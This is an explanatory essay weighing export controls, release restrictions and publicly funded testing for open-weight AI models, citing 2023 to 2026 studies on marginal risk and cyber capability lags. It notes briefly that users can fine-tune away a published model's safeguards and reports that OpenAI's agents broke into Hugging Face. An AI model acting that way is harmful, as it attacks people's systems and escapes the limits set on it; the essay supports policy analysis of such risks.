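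Export rules work better for closed models than for open ones. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A developer that posts weights on a public website makes them available in every country at once, and no later order can switch them off. An export rule must therefore either forbid publication or exempt open models. Just Security published an argument that export controls on open models would not fully contain them, and that officials should instead decide how each model may be released based on its risk.

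### The case for waiting

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted that open publication had mostly done more good than harm, and thought the models of 2023 were not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they worried that models that could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure might arrive soon.

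Seger and colleagues expected publishing highly capable models to help attackers more than publishing software does. Users can remove a published model's safeguards or fine-tune it (train it a little further), which may give it dangerous new abilities. Fixes are hard to develop, and nobody can make users install them. They concluded that developers should not publish some highly capable models, at least initially, and that governments should enforce this when the stakes are high enough. A later release might be safe once society had better defences.

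A developer that waits can still publish later, whereas one that publishes can't change its mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is, publishing it will do $1bn more harm than good, at $20m a month for 50 months. If it isn't, publishing it will do $10m of good a month. Six months of testing would show which it is. The expected gain from waiting is:

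(10% × $1bn) − (90% × 6 × $10m) = $100m − $54m = $46m

If the chance of danger were only 5%, waiting would lose $7m on average. A release can't be undone, which is a good reason to test the model first, but it doesn't justify withholding every model that might conceivably be dangerous.

Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers and auditors supervised access to reduce the drawbacks of delaying an open-weight release. This would preserve some of the benefit to research, but the developer would again choose who could test its model.

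### Marginal risk

The main reply came in February 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the important quantity is marginal risk, or how much a release adds to the harm that people can already do with closed models and other tools, such as a web search:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

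Suppose criminals already break into 1,000 clinics a year. If an open model helped them break into 150 more but helped security staff prevent 200 break-ins, its marginal risk would be −50 break-ins, and publishing it would make clinics safer.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing a release in six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

1. Specify the threat, meaning who would misuse the model and how.
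2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of what the release would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams. It found that past studies mostly did not clearly measure marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It did not conclude that open models were safe.

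The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, took a similar view. NTIA (2024) considered restricting open models, monitoring them, or simply promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised against restricting the systems then available. It thought the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Its advice depended on the government being able to collect evidence and respond quickly, which requires much of the testing that the subsidy would pay for.

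In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, but they can still disagree about what to compare an open model with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive tests and an outside audit for open models that exceed the best closed ones. But the comparison should be with the models attackers can use, which may not include the best closed ones. Only selected organisations can use Claude Mythos Preview, for example, so an open model that merely matched its hacking ability would give criminals something they could not get before.

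It also matters whether a regulator compares each new open model only with the one before it. If every model adds 5% to the harm from its predecessor, each looks harmless, but after ten releases the harm has risen by 63%. The regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date.

Evidence of misuse has grown since 2024, but little of it measures marginal risk. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from the same month that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into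 working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Judging the marginal risk would also require knowing what the same work costs with a closed model or a skilled person.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of about three months.

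The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its private tests of models from 2025. It tested two Chinese models:

- GLM-5.2, Z.ai's earlier model, matched the best closed models from four months before on short exercises, and one from almost seven months before on a simulated attack on a whole network.
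- DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the exercises. On the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at hacking even then. Its lag on that test was therefore more than seven months.

The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either of the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model, which might partly make up for V4-Pro's lower ability.

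In October, Epoch AI estimated from GLM-5.3 that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in hacking. This does not necessarily mean the gap had grown since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

Researchers can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up with an older closed one. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI and CAISI, the American testing centre, later tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

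A short lag weakens a restriction by one country. In the earlier example, suppose the United States makes a developer wait, and four months later a Chinese developer publishes an equally good and equally dangerous model. Waiting now prevents only four months of harm and costs honest users four months of benefit:

(10% × 4 × $20m) − (90% × 4 × $10m) = $8m − $36m = −$28m

With these numbers, waiting would be worthwhile only if foreign developers took more than 27 months to catch up. An American rule would also miss most of the models that matter, since Chinese developers supply practically all of the up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

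But a short lag also makes each open release more consequential, because defenders have had less time to prepare. Suppose a new closed model can find 100 flaws, and companies with access to it fix ten a month. They will have fixed them all if an equally capable open model arrives after ten months, but 60 will remain if it arrives after four. The backlog from Anthropic's Glasswing project suggests that real maintainers have been slower than this.

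A few more months could therefore be very valuable, but only a restriction that covers the leading open developers can provide them. The short lag is a reason to seek an agreement that includes China rather than an American rule that covers only American developers.

### What governments and developers were doing in late 2026

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, exporters would need a licence for the core technology of some models trained on "important data". The rule would cover models that have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also mentions a threshold of 10²⁶ computing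 operations. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that tools that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure would face an outright export ban.

The draft would not ban open-weight models, because it exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for publishing AI openly. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes this licensing as "immediate approval upon filing". If officials approve everything, the licences will mainly give them a record of what developers publish. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

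Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models. Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. The companies may be anticipating the rules, but they may also have commercial reasons. Transpacifica notes that Alibaba apparently withheld an earlier flagship for business reasons.

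The White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to a general ban, according to a July New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models. Instead, American policy was moving towards supporting American open models and banning government purchases of Chinese models.

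The government has also restricted the computing power that developers need for training. A rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship until 2027. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. The rule might lengthen the lag without any restriction on publication, but it would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that the effect would vary between developers and depend partly on how well Chinese chips work for long training runs.

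In July, twenty-five technology companies, investors and foundations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter against early restrictions on open-weight models. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* summarises their argument that restrictions would reduce competition and drive innovation overseas, and that open weights let many more people find and fix problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, but The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Both sides have a commercial stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper Chinese competitors and most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models.

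Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week but a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a well-staffed technology company can start using a new model much faster than a hospital can.

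### Testing without permission

Open weights give testers access that public money can't easily buy from a closed developer. AISI said it would test Kimi K3 as soon as the weights were public, and it did not need to negotiate what it could examine. A tester with the weights can also study the model's internal workings, modify the model, and run it without the filters a developer would normally put around it.

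When a model's weights are open, other testers can repeat the work on the same file. This is harder with a closed model because the developer may change or retire it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that retiring models has already made some research impossible to reproduce. METR, for example, could not rerun the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. If that model had been open, anyone with enough computing power could have tried to reproduce its behaviour.

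Even with a model's weights, a tester needs the training data to find out whether it included the test questions or where a bias came from, and developers of open models rarely publish that data. She also can't see how people are using the thousands of copies in circulation.

A restriction would prevent some of this research, but the loss would be limited if it covered only a few of the most capable models, because many methods for studying a model's internal workings can be developed on weaker ones. The loss would be greater for research on dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, and testers would then need the supervised access that Seger and colleagues recommend.

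### Making open models safer before release

A developer can also try to make the weights less dangerous before publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Ordinary safeguards teach a model to refuse requests it could fulfil, and users can undo that training.

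In some experiments, filtering training data greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt, with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that details of the method may explain the difference, but developers often don't say how much data they removed, which makes comparison difficult.

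Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for general tendencies such as using toxic language. It may work badly for hacking, because much of the knowledge used to attack computers also helps people defend them. The reduced hacking abilities of the new Chinese models are therefore worth testing independently. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training was a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness.

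Researchers are also trying to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can defeat any safeguard, so the aim is to make that training expensive. A high cost would deter amateurs working alone, but it might delay wider misuse only until one skilled group restored a dangerous ability and published the altered model.

Tests before release should include attempts to alter the model, since a model that seems harmless as published may become dangerous after a little extra training. A staged release lets the developer watch how people use a hosted version and add protections before publishing the weights. Both methods delay release, but by much less than a ban would.

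### Subsidy and restriction compared

| | Publicly funded testing | Restricting open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Flaws in open and closed systems, if someone acts on the findings | Misuse by people who run their own copy of a dangerous model |
| Cost and who bears it | Taxpayers pay, or developers do through a levy | Developers lose customers, users lose cheap and private models, and taxpayers pay for enforcement |
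| Enforceability across borders | Anyone can test a foreign open model, but can't make its developer fix it | Weak unless the countries that supply the leading open models take part |
| Reversibility | A government can stop paying, but nobody can withdraw published details | A government can lift the rule and let developers publish later |
| Effect on research | More findings and better methods | Fewer models that outsiders can study without permission |

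Restricting open-weight releases and publicly funding independent testing address different risks. A ban on open weights would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they ran on closed models. It also would not have made the face-recognition systems in Gender Shades more accurate. For flaws like these, premise 5 is easy to accept.

Premise 5 is much harder to defend for a model that would give criminals a dangerous ability they can't get elsewhere. A tester may discover the ability, but if the developer can publish the model anyway, people can only use the finding to prepare. Preventing one such release could be worth more than years of ordinary testing. Nobody has estimated the benefits of both policies in comparable units, so the claim that testing does more good for its cost rests on a judgement about how likely such a model is and whether other countries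 would also withhold it.

### A threshold needs a trustworthy test

A restriction based on a model's abilities works only as well as the test that measures them. Suppose developers want to publish 50 open models in a year, five of them dangerous. The precise test from the earlier example, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, would miss one dangerous model and block about two harmless ones. The crude test, which wrongly flags 40% of harmless models, would also miss one dangerous model but would block 18 harmless ones. Better tests therefore make a restriction much less of a burden on honest developers and users.

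Governments can avoid testing by using a simpler threshold, such as a model's size, but size is only loosely related to danger. A top-ten ranking has the additional problem that a model can drop out without becoming any safer, because its competitors improved. Tests of what a model can do are better, provided that testers try hard enough to bring out its full ability. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not optimise its setup for them. A regulator using the same results might approve a model that a determined user could push above the threshold.

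The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to combine testing with openness. American developers would get an exemption from competition law so they could cooperate on security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would give developers a reason to want prompt evaluations, but it might also pressure testers to approve a model by the promised date. Testers would find it easier to refuse if the developers didn't choose or pay them.

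Publishing test results can also conflict with restricting open-weight releases. When AISI named GLM-5.2 as the most capable open model at hacking, it warned companies but also told criminals which model to download. For a model that is already public, the warning is probably worth this risk, because attackers can compare models themselves. If testers find a dangerous ability before release, they can first tell the developer and the regulator, who can still keep the weights private. Current American policy makes this less likely, because the White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web in August.
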